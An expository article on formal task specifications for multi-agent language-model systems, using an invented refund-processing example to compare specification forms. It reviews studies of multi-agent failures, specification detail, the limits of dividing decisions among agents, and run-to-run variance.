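# Formal task specifications for multi-agent language-model systems, and what they do for reproducibility and safety

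## What is a task specification, and what makes it formal?

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of software agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that divide one job among themselves and exchange messages or files to finish it. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) adds that the agents share an environment and may compete as well as cooperate. The orchestrator is the program or agent that splits the job, assigns the parts and decides who acts next. The harness is the software around the models: prompts, tools, memory, message routing, limits and scoring code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the harness as turning a model's output into actions and the outcomes of those actions back into input for the model.

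A task specification states what a multi-agent system is to achieve, from which starting state, under which constraints, and how someone will judge success. It is more careful than the ordinary prose request people usually give such a system. A specification is formal when its language has a fixed syntax and meaning, so that a program can check statements in it. Some researchers hold that nobody can reproduce a system's results or check claims about its safety until someone has defined its task formally.

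Take an invented shop that hands its refunds to three agents. The Reader extracts the order from a customer's message, the Checker applies the refund policy, and the Payer pays. The manager starts them with two sentences:

> Read each customer's message, check it against our refund policy and pay what is due. Get approval for anything over 100, and never refund an order twice.

A new employee would probably cope with this. The agents have only the text, and the text leaves a good deal open:

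- 100 what? A customer who paid in dollars or Swiss francs may fall on either side of the line, depending on the currency and the day's exchange rate.
- What is one order? Someone buys the same lamp twice in an afternoon and writes about both. Those may be two orders or one order with a duplicate entry. And if the customer has already had 30 euros back for a scratch, does paying the rest count as a second refund?
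- Who may approve? The manager, any employee, or the Checker, which is perfectly able to write the word "approved"?
- When should the agents stop? If the bank does not confirm a payment, the Payer may try again, and a retry after a lost confirmation is a good way to pay twice.

(The manager meant euros, and meant a human approver.) The request is underspecified, meaning that several incompatible results would satisfy it. Two teams could each build the three agents faithfully from those sentences, and one system would pay where the other refused. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) give a smaller example in *Specifications*. The time it takes to go from Venice to Paris depends on whether the cities are in Italy and France or in California and Texas. People resolve such ambiguity, they point out, by asking clarifying questions, remembering earlier tasks and knowing the person who asks, but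 a prompt often comes without any of these aids.

### Three things under one name

If the manager had written a task specification, it would mention messages, orders, refunds and approvals, but not agents. It would apply equally whether three agents, one agent or a clerk with a spreadsheet did the work. It would include a success predicate, a test that returns true or false for the final state of a run. For the shop, the test might roughly be that the refund record shows the sum that the policy allows, with a human approval beside it if the sum is above 100 euros.

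A system description specifies the agents, models, tools and workflow used to do the task. *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Härer, 2025) gives its description in JSON, a plain-text data format. The description lists types of agent with their prompts and actions, the functions they can call, and the settings for each agent and model. If the shop swaps the Checker's model for a newer one, the system description changes but the task stays the same.

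Behavioural rules govern how a run proceeds. They apply to the trace, the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and results. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) gives two such rules for an airline's customer-service agent: before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights, and it must take the refund amount from a lookup of the reservation. The paper judges a run on utility, meaning that the environment ends up in the state the user wanted, and on conformance, meaning that every tool call met its conditions and every policy rule held over the trace. A run can pass on either count and fail on the other. If a Payer sends the right sum before the Checker has done its check, the run reaches the right state but breaks a rule. If the Payer never pays anybody, the run breaks no prohibition but fails on utility.

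In practice, specifications mix the three. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of specification that agents receive, including task instructions, policies, tool schemas, operating procedures, skill files (reusable instructions for one kind of work) and contracts for output files. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), an agent's "spec" contains its role, its tools, its dependencies on other agents, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the criteria for verifying its work. In Härer's file, the network-security agent's entry contains both the prompt and the expected answer, a particular network address. Keeping all this in one file is fine, but when an author writes that "a specification" made a system reproducible or safe, a reader has to work out which of the three did it.

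### What to do, and how to check it

Stoica and colleagues draw another distinction, between a *statement specification*, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify that a solution adheres to that statement. In ordinary software development, the statement specification is a requirements document and the solution specification is a set of tests. In Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, the statement specification is a formal specification and the solution specification is a proof that the code meets it.

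A single sentence can sometimes both state a task and give people a way to check the answer. "Solve x³ − x = 0" does this, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is just as clear, but someone who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell from the question that "Mississippi" is wrong. The manager's request is a vague statement specification with almost no solution specification. An auditor who arrived the next morning could not tell from it which records to open or what they should contain.

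The distinction is useful but fits behavioural rules a little awkwardly. Most of the solution specifications that Stoica and colleagues describe are tests of outputs, and a test of the shop's final refund record would miss a payment that went out before the check. A solution specification can cover this rule only if the trace counts as part of the output.

They claim that specifications let engineers verify that a system works, debug it when it does not, split it into modules, reuse existing modules, and let the system make decisions without human supervision. For the shop, modularity would mean replacing the Checker without rewriting the Payer. Unsupervised decisions are the most demanding use, because when a system pays refunds overnight, nobody is watching to notice a mistake and reverse it.

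The support for this is mostly historical. Stoica and colleagues argue from cars, chips and database engines, and from a table that lists well-known LLM failures with possible fixes, which it does not test. In one entry, which is close to the running example, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket was eligible for a refund, and the airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had said. The suggested fix is to specify policies and verify answers against them. This seems only partly right to me, since the airline evidently already had a policy and lacked the check.

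### One requirement, written four ways

Formality comes in degrees, and a single requirement of the shop is enough to show them.

| Form | The requirement | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | No order gets a second refund. | Nothing with certainty |
| Schema field | Every payment request has a field `already_refunded`, which holds true or false. | The field is present and holds one of the two values |
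| Contract condition | Before the payment, the refund record has no entry for this order. Afterwards it has exactly one. | Each payment call, against the record, at the moment of the call |
| Logic in plain words | For any two successful refund payments in the trace, the order numbers differ. | The whole trace, whichever agents made the calls |

A program cannot evaluate the prose version directly. The shop could ask another language model to judge each payment against it, and many systems use similar checks. He et al. describe such guardrails as easy to deploy but probabilistic, with no formal guarantee.

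A program can check the schema field, but the check covers very little. A Payer that writes "false" for an order refunded yesterday still passes. Stoica and colleagues call an output schema a weak form of solution specification because it captures mostly the syntax of an output and little of its meaning. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives a small example of a stronger specification. Its code-review agent takes a request number that must be an integer, and a separate validation rule requires the number to be greater than zero, so −7 satisfies the schema but fails the rule.

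A contract is a pair of conditions that state what an agent or tool may assume at the start and what it must guarantee at the end. He et al. illustrate their contracts with a payment tool that requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number. Conditions like these cover only a call's own inputs and outputs, so they can't catch a second refund. To catch one, the shop's condition must include a check of the refund record. That check can still fail if two Payers read the record at the same moment, find no entry, and both pay.

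The logical version covers that case, because both payments appear in the trace. It is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite point (here, the second payment). A program can check the trace after the run, or a runtime monitor can check it during the run and block the offending call. A checker can also test an agent's plan against such rules before the first tool call, as He and colleagues do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and compiles each into a small automaton whose verdicts are deterministic.

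But the formula also has a gap, because a trace records only one run. If the customer writes again next week, a new run begins with an empty trace, and the formula holds in both runs even though the customer has been refunded twice. The cruder contract condition would have caught this, because the refund record outlasts the run. So each of the four forms does not always protect more than the one before it. The coverage of a formal statement depends on what it can refer to, and a rule over one run can prevent a second refund only if the starting state includes earlier refunds.

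A specification can also be formal without being deterministic. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue with random arrival and service times. Its mathematical description is unambiguous, although nobody can predict when the next customer will arrive. Similarly, the shop's specification could allow any wording in the reply to the customer and still define the sum exactly.

Some requirements, such as "Answer politely", are hard to formalize because they have no obvious predicate. Li and colleagues' runtime enforces the requirements for which it has a qualified check and leaves ambiguous or subjective ones as advice to the agent, so their guarantee covers only the enforced requirements. Languages for fully unambiguous specifications, such as Coq, TLA+, Alloy and Lean, have existed for a long time, but Stoica and colleagues note that the difficulty of writing in them has confined them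 to a narrow set of uses where failure is very expensive, such as chip design and reactor control.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *A technique for software module specification with examples*, Parnas (1972) wanted a module's description to be precise and complete enough that a programmer could write software to work with the module using no other information. His secondary goal was to include only what the programmer needed for this. In the refund example, a specification that omits the currency fails the main goal, and one that prescribes which model the Checker must use probably fails the secondary goal.

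In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) sought reliability, which he defined as correctness combined with robustness. In *Design by Contract*, an interview with Venners, Meyer describes a contract between two software elements as an "explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits". *ET*, a tutorial for the programming language Eiffel, gives a bank deposit as an example. The caller must supply a non-negative amount, and in return the routine guarantees an updated list of deposits and an updated balance.

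*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) applies the same technique to LLM agents, with preconditions and postconditions between the steps of a workflow. Its examples include constraints on financial transactions. The technique transfers naturally but only partly, because Parnas and Meyer used it to specify the interfaces between parts of a program, and sound interfaces between Reader, Checker and Payer do not by themselves specify what the shop wants.

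### The claim, in two parts

The claim that a multi-agent system needs a formal task specification combines a claim about reproducibility with a claim about safety, and one could easily be true and the other false.

A system is repeatable if the same team gets consistent results when it runs the system again, and reproducible if another team gets consistent results from the published description and materials. Even repeatability is hard to take for granted. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested an agent that reads hazard codes from images of chemical-safety pages, using saved snapshots so that the input never changed. The agent's output still varied from run to run, which a single pass through the benchmark would not have shown.

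The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, draws a finer distinction. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original programs and data, and "replicated" when the group develops everything itself. ACM swapped the meanings of the two words that year, so older papers may use them the other way round. Neither badge requires identical output. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), results need only agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. Somebody has to set that tolerance, and for refunds the sum matters far more than the wording of the greeting.

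According to the reproducibility claim, a team without a formal task specification either cannot get consistent results or cannot tell whether it has. Härer makes a similar point when he writes that systematic evaluation requires defined specifications. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) implemented two published agent designs in its own framework and found that the code differed only marginally, although the papers described the designs in starkly different terms. Both works, however, call for better system descriptions, which a team needs to rerun the shop's three agents. A team that builds its own agents for the same job needs the task specification more than a system description.

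The safety claim is that without a formal specification nobody can check a statement such as "this system never refunds an order twice". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) writes such a check as π ⊨ φ, which means that the plan π, a sequence of actions, satisfies the safety property φ. Without φ there is nothing to check the plan against. The paper reviews 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck, and finds that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. This finding is consistent with the safety claim but doesn't establish it, because with no examples of such guarantees we can't tell what produces them. The paper also defines φ as a behavioural rule over a sequence of actions, so it too is different from a statement of the task.

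Both claims are claims of necessity, so they are easier to refute than to confirm. The strict form of the reproducibility claim would be false if other teams reproduced the results of even one system that began from a prose request. The weaker claim that formal specifications help could still be true.

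## Do badly specified tasks cause multi-agent systems to fail?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured failure rates from 41% to 86.7% in open-source multi-agent systems. To find out what had gone wrong, they collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, in which agents wrote small programs, fixed bugs in existing software, solved mathematics problems or did errands across apps and websites. They used the traces to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes. MAST gives a rough idea of how often each one occurs, but it is harder to tell whether a better task description would have prevented the failures.

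### Failures in recorded runs

Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, with no prior list of failures to look for. Three annotators then labelled batches of five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Labelling all 1,642 traces this way would have taken far too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them using the experts' definitions and examples. On held-out traces, its kappa with the experts was 0.77, and it caught 77% of the failures they had marked.

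The 14 modes fall into three categories. System design issues account for about 44% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and problems with verification for 24%. An earlier version of the paper called the first category "specification issues", and the October 2025 version renamed it. The new name fits better because the category includes failures that a clearer task would not obviously prevent, such as needless repetition of steps (15.7%, the most common mode of all) and loss of the conversation history (2.8%). The 44% figure is therefore not a measure of how many failures bad specifications cause.

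These are the modes that bear most directly on the task specification:

| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures | Possible link to the task specification |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | A requirement existed, and the system did not meet it. |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% | The stopping condition was missing, or the agents missed it. |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Some information was missing or unclear. |
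| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody said how to check the result, or nobody did the check. |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The check tested the wrong thing, or tested it badly. |

When an agent disobeys a specification, the failure doesn't show that the specification was incomplete. If the Payer sends 150 euros without the approval that the manager asked for, the manager's request already covered this point, although a more formal version might help a monitor stop the payment. The failure mode closest to true underspecification is failing to ask for clarification, which accounts for 6.8% of failures. All the rows of the table together account for about 48%, so the share of failures attributed to specifications depends heavily on which modes are counted.

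Even the 6.8% probably includes some clear tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a system to give five stars to every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent needs an access token, but it receives a password and uses that instead. The task was clear enough, and the missing information was how one agent should get a credential from another.

A run with AG2, a toolkit for building agents, is closer to a case of an underspecified task. The agents had to solve a math problem about ribbon for gift bows that gave neither the length of the ribbon nor the size of a bow. The assistant correctly replied that the problem was unsolvable, but the other agent repeatedly told it to continue. Cemri and colleagues count this as a failure to recognize when to stop, but the problem was also missing information, and the harness had no way to accept "unsolvable" as an answer.

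A multi-agent system can fail even when its task is well specified. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess. The program passed its reviews because the reviewers checked little more than whether the code compiled. The rules of chess are about as complete as a specification can be, and the agents could have tested the program against them.

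The strongest evidence against blaming the task alone is that failure counts changed when the tasks stayed the same. Cemri and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with each of two open models. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the annotator found that 12 of the MetaGPT runs and 35 of the ChatDev runs violated the task specification. With CodeLlama, a smaller model, the counts rose to 94 for MetaGPT and 76 for ChatDev. Failure to recognize when to stop varied even more between frameworks, with 3 cases in MetaGPT and 94 in ChatDev when both used Qwen. The wording of the tasks can't explain these differences, though it might still explain failures that occur in every combination of framework and model.

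A run can also receive a failure label and still succeed. In a smaller set of MetaGPT runs, the annotator found that agents disobeyed the task specification in 33.3% of the successful runs and 16.7% of the unsuccessful ones. In both MetaGPT and ChatDev, failure to recognize when to stop appeared only in unsuccessful runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that a missing or ignored stopping condition does more damage than disobeying the specification in general.

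All these figures come from runs of models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. A model that follows instructions better would probably produce a different mix of failures. Cemri and colleagues also concentrated on failures that better design, coordination or verification might reduce. MAST is therefore useful to people who build these systems, but it cannot show how far the models themselves are responsible for the failures.

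### What happened when the instructions changed

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. They report that improved role specifications raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rewritten prompts give the chief executive agent the authority to end a discussion, tell the programmer who its superiors are, and instruct the tester to look for edge cases. The line that passes on the customer's task is unchanged. In the terms of the previous section, the system description changed but the task specification did not, so the improvement is not direct evidence for better task specifications.

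Redesigning ChatDev's workflow raised its success rate by 15.6 points, to 40.6%. The paper's main text describes the change as an added check against the task's high-level objective. According to the appendix, ChatDev now loops back through its work until the chief technology officer agent confirms that all reviews are satisfied or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This also changes the system description, although it makes the agents compare the program with the customer's request more often.

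Both gains come from a set of only 32 tasks, so the success rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks. Even if the redesigned system solved the same eight tasks as the original and five more, an exact sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the success rate rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new workflow. The changes may well have helped, but the evidence is weak.

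The AG2 experiment is better, because Cemri and colleagues repeated it six times on 200 school mathematics problems. A revised prompt raised accuracy from about 85% to 90% with GPT-4 and from about 84% to 89% with GPT-4o. Part of the revision changes the task specification by stating which answer to return when a problem lacks the necessary data, which the old prompt left open (the ribbon problem shows why this matters). But the new prompt also adds a verification section, reorganizes the instructions and advises the model to breathe deeply, so nobody can tell which change raised accuracy.

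In one case, making the customer's request more explicit did not fix the program. ChatDev was writing a version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. The first request was for a standard game with a daily word, and ChatDev's program used a fixed list of words. The second request ruled out a fixed word bank and required a new word selected at random each day. ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors.

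Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in how the system interprets specifications. They suggest that a well-designed system should need only minimal, clear input from its user, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that users must define their tasks formally. The Wordle case supports them only weakly, because the second request, though more explicit about the word bank, was not necessarily a better specification. It didn't say where a program without a fixed list should get its words, and it included no test that would have caught a fixed list.

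### What developers report

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied bug reports from these systems in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They started from 22,848 closed issues filed in 21 projects before mid-November 2025. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and manual review reduced these to 944. In a pilot on 500 issues, the model appears to have missed 20 of the 102 that human readers considered relevant, so the final set may lack about a fifth of the relevant reports.

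Orchestration and execution problems were the largest group, at 22.0% of the issues. Memory and state problems followed at 14.7%, and feature requests made up 13.2%. The researchers could identify causes for only 57.2% of the issues. Of the 540 causes they recorded, workflow problems made up 29.4%, tool integration 11.7% and memory 11.1%. They sorted the causes into 14 categories, none of which is unclear task specification.

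This is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because people file bug reports when they think the software is at fault. If the manager of the refund shop asked for approval "over 100" and the system applied the limit in dollars instead of euros, she would probably rewrite the request without telling the framework's developers. An issue tracker will therefore contain few vague requests, even if they do a lot of damage.

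The reports show how much can go wrong after a clear instruction. In one project, the user specified a domain, but the agents repeatedly used example.com because the context never got from their memory to their tools. In another, the workflow stopped after the first agent. A formal specification of the refund task would not repair a framework that stops after running the Reader, but it would at least expose the failure, because the success predicate would return false.

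Some of the bugs are smaller specification problems. A manager agent in CrewAI, one of the frameworks in the study, passed structured data to a delegation tool whose schema explicitly required plain text. Contracts between agents can catch such mismatches, but they don't address whether the customer's task was clear.

### An experiment on missing detail

The bug reports and traces are both limited because nobody varied the specification while keeping everything else the same. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) did this with 51 programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, which combines data with the functions (called methods) that work on it. The study described each task at four levels of detail and compared one agent that wrote the whole class with two agents that each wrote half of the methods. The two agents could not talk to each other, and a program simply pasted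 their methods together.

To make disagreements more likely, he told one agent to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, which look up each item by a key. The first agent's code usually breaks when given the second agent's data. The scores below are the average share of tests that the finished class passed with Claude Sonnet 4. The last column is a ratio used later.

| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents | Two agents' score as a share of one agent's |
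|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 66% |
| Full descriptions without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 55% |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 55% |
| Only the names and inputs of the methods | 55.8% | 24.6% | 44% |

Less detail led to worse results. Because the tasks and models stayed the same from row to row, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than MAST provides. But the single agent lost about 33 points between the top and bottom rows, almost as many as the pair, which lost about 34. Bad specifications are therefore a problem for LLM agents in general. The gap between one agent and two stayed between 29 and 35 points, with no statistically significant change across the four levels. When Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap ranged from 25.5 to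 38.8 points.

The table also shows that the pair lost more points when the worked examples were removed (15.2) than when the data structures' names were removed later (6.5), although Chacón Sartori treats the second step as the critical one. The difference was even larger with Haiku, at 24.4 points against 4.9. A description that includes the names might tell both agents to add an item to a particular list, so that they make the same choice whatever their habits.

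These examples are doctests, which show a call to a method and the result it must return. Python can run them as tests, so they are small pieces of formal specification inside a mostly informal description. They also show how the data is stored. This may be the main reason they helped, because the two agents' methods could work together only if both agents stored the data in the same way. The order of removal never varied, so the experiment didn't measure how much removing the names first would have mattered.

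#### Can a better specification repair the damage?

Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from the failures. To test this, he had the two agents write their halves from the bare names and inputs, then gave both halves to a third agent to merge. The merging agent received either the same bare specification or the full one, with or without a report of the conflicts that a program had found between the two halves. The scores for 53 tasks were:

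| What the merging agent received | No conflict report | Conflict report |
|---|---|---|
| Only the names and inputs of the methods | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full specification scored 88.3%, and the merging agent did just as well, so the specification apparently repaired the damage. But a merging agent that sees the whole specification and all the code is in much the same position as a single agent. With the bare specification, the merging agent scored 52.7%, close to the single agent's 55.8% in the main experiment. The two agents' work seems to have contributed almost nothing, and the merging agent may have rewritten most of the class. The result shows that one agent with a good specification can fix the results of a divided job, but the work is then no longer divided.

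In one task, a system for student grades, the first agent stored students, courses and scores in lists, and the second used dictionaries for all three. The combined program failed all 31 tests. A merging agent with the full specification passed 30, the same as a single agent working alone. With only the bare specification, the merging agent could not tell which agent was right, so the conflict report did not help. It passed 14 tests without the report and 2 with it.

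On the barest specifications, 97% of the tasks flagged by the program that found the conflicts went on to fail, and the program needed no further calls to a language model. It missed about a third of the failures there, presumably including cases where both agents chose dictionaries but gave the keys different names. It remains unclear why pasting the two halves together scored 0.0% in this experiment and 24.6% in the main one, since the agents worked from the same bare specification both times.

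#### Coordination or missing information?

The main comparison had a flaw, in that the single agent could see the constructor, the method that sets up the data each time a program creates an object of the class, and the pair could not. A single look at it would have settled the question of lists or dictionaries. Chacón Sartori therefore ran a further experiment on 50 tasks in which he showed or hid the constructor for both arrangements. These are averages over the four levels of detail:

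| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered scores by 11 to 15 points, a drop he calls the information effect. Splitting the work lowered them by 16 to 20 points, which he calls the coordination effect. Even with the full description and a visible constructor, two agents scored 70.8%, compared with 88.4% for one.

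How much of this gap comes from coordination is less certain. Only the two agents had the opposite habits planted in their prompts. They also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's choices more random than the single agent's setting of 0. Chacón Sartori argues that the planted habits cannot explain the gap, because it persisted when both agents saw the same constructor. But the agents still had the habits in that condition. A fairer comparison would include two agents without those habits and a single agent at the higher temperature.

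The two agents also had to work without exchanging messages. The Reader, Checker and Payer can pass notes, and a note such as "the amount is in euros" may settle a question that the specification leaves open. The experiment is therefore a hard test of how far a specification can replace communication, and the size of the gap would probably be different in the refund shop.

### Why ambiguity costs a group more

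There is a simple reason to expect trouble when several agents interpret the same vague request. Suppose a phrase has *m* equally likely readings and *n* agents each choose one independently. Whatever the first agent chooses, each of the others matches it with probability 1/*m*. The probability that all of them agree is therefore

(1/*m*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *m*⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

The manager's request left four questions open: the currency, the meaning of one order, who may approve, and when to stop. If each question has two equally likely readings, and the Reader, Checker and Payer choose independently every time, all three agree on any one question with probability 25%. They agree on all four with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. A single agent that keeps to its own choices avoids these disagreements.

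The assumptions are pessimistic. Most readings are not equally likely, and agents that run on the same model will tend to make the same guess. If each agent independently picks the more natural of two readings 90% of the time, all three agree on one question with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, and on all four with probability 28%. Some questions also don't concern every agent. For example, the Reader's task doesn't depend on who may approve a refund. The calculation shows how quickly small ambiguities add up, but it isn't a forecast for any particular system.

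It also concerns only agreement. A single agent would always agree with itself, but if it guessed at random, it would pick the reading the manager meant on all four questions only one time in sixteen. Three copies of the same model might all take "100" to mean dollars when the manager meant something else, and the shop would then consistently apply the wrong policy.

Chacón Sartori's results fit this picture in one respect. If a class works only when the agents are competent and their choices are compatible, the last column of his main table roughly measures compatibility, which falls from 66% to 44% as the description loses detail. But the gap between the pair and the single agent hardly changes in percentage points, so whether ambiguity hurt the pair more depends on how one measures the harm. He also gave the agents opposite habits, so they were likely to agree even less often than by chance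 on details the description left out.

#### The view from distributed systems

A related difficulty in distributed systems is the consensus problem, in which several processes must agree on a value, though each sees only its own data and the messages it receives. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one process may crash. This result does not depend on how capable the processes are, so using a better language model would not remove the limitation.

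Engineers get around the theorem with timeouts, randomness or a leader that decides for the rest. The shop has easier ways to reach agreement. The manager can answer the open questions in advance, which leaves the agents nothing to settle, or an orchestrator can choose one reading and send it to every agent. The argument from distributed systems therefore supports the need for a shared decision, and a formal task specification is only one way to record it.

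#### One decision-maker with the same information

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result about dividing a decision among agents. They model a multi-agent system as a network without loops, in which each agent receives some information and passes messages onward until a final agent chooses an action. All agents share some information, such as the user's request, but other information, such as the result of a database lookup, may reach only one agent.

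Let *E* be all the information that enters the system from outside, *Y* the correct answer, *A* the action that the system finally takes, and ℓ(*A*, *Y*) the loss from that action. Ao and colleagues show that

𝔼[ℓ(*A*, *Y*)] ≥ *V*(*E*; ℓ),

where *V*(*E*; ℓ) is the lowest average loss that any decision-maker could achieve with direct access to *E*. The proof is short. Every message depends only on the information that entered the system, plus perhaps some randomness that has nothing to do with the answer. The messages therefore contain nothing about *Y* that was not already in *E*, and a central decision-maker who sees all of *E* can do at least as well as the network.

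If all agents start with the same information, the design of the network affects the result only by changing the message that reaches the final agent. No arrangement of planners, workers and critics can do better than the best single summary of the evidence that fits within that message's size limit. In a chain of agents, each hand-off either preserves the information about the right answer or loses some of it. Under one common measure of loss, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the losses from the hand-offs add up.

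Ao and colleagues tested relays of agents on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers. A single GPT-4.1 mini agent got 90.7% right. Accuracy fell to 41.2% when the question passed through two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. The last figure is below the 25% expected from guessing. Lost information alone should not push accuracy below chance, so the relay probably also produced misleading messages or unusable answers. A three-agent relay with a different message format got 75.2% right. The experiment shows that relays can greatly reduce accuracy, but the relays it tested were evidently poor ones.

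The theorem is about an ideal decision-maker, and real language models are not ideal. A model may miss a line in a long document that a specialized agent would have found, so dividing the work can help in practice even though it adds no information. A shop may also want separate agents to limit what each one can do, since an agent that reads customers' messages perhaps should not be able to send money.

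Ao and colleagues conclude that experiments comparing one agent with several should give both the same outside information and the same capacity for messages. Otherwise, a gain from extra information may look like a gain from teamwork. Unequal information can also make teamwork look harmful. Chacón Sartori's first comparison gave the single agent an extra piece of information, and his follow-up with the constructor was a sensible correction.

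The result also distinguishes discussing existing information from getting new information. If the three agents discuss what "100" means, they may settle on one reading, but they can't learn what the manager intended unless they already had the evidence. Asking the manager can settle it, because her answer is new information. Ao and colleagues make the same point about verification. An agent that rereads the existing material can't improve on the best decision that material allows, but an executable test or an outside check can. New information helped in their experiment, where accuracy on 200 questions about an invented body of knowledge was 24.3% without access to it and 82.7% with a tool that could look things up.

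## Why do repeated runs and repeated studies of one task disagree?

Suppose the manager answers every question that her request left open, then sends one customer's message through the same three agents ten times. They may pay 80 euros in eight runs, 30 euros in another and nothing in the last. The system then has poor repeatability, which a clearer request will not fully fix. If a second team builds the shop from a published description and its agents succeed in 65% of cases, while the first team reported 80%, the difference may be chance. It may also come from something the description left open, such as the time limit or how to treat unfinished cases.

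### How identical runs come apart

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every candidate token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software usually picks one at random, with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same text.

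Even when a language model is set to always choose the highest-scoring token, it often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists several reasons: the limited precision of computer arithmetic, parallel computation, optimizations for particular hardware, and batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4). A language model computes very long sums, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The rounding errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which token scores higher.

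Other differences arise outside the model. If two agents write to a shared log at the same time, the faster one's message appears first, so the next agent's prompt can differ between runs. Live tools also change between runs. A website may time out, or the refund record may have gained an entry. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, point out that changes in model endpoints, tool interfaces, scheduling defaults and software libraries can alter an agent's behaviour before another group reruns it. They don't measure how much each of these matters. Freezing the inputs is not enough to make runs agree, however, as the earlier example of the agent that read hazard codes from saved snapshots shows.

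Small differences matter because models build on their own output. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token and found that the runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, then take different approaches to the problem. Their agents worked alone, but a multi-agent system also passes differences from one agent to the next, because the Reader's note becomes part of the Checker's prompt.

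Say a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and no shade. In one run the Reader notes "damaged lamp", and the Checker applies the rule for damaged goods and asks a human to approve 120 euros. In another run the Reader notes "missing part", and the Checker allows 30 euros for a new shade, which no human ever sees. Both notes are true. (The difference need not always spread. If the Reader may pass on only an order number and a category from a fixed list, variations in its wording disappear at that point, although a wrong category still gets through.)

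### How much runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much repeated runs disagree on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each fix. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every issue, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the issues in one harness at a temperature of 0.6.

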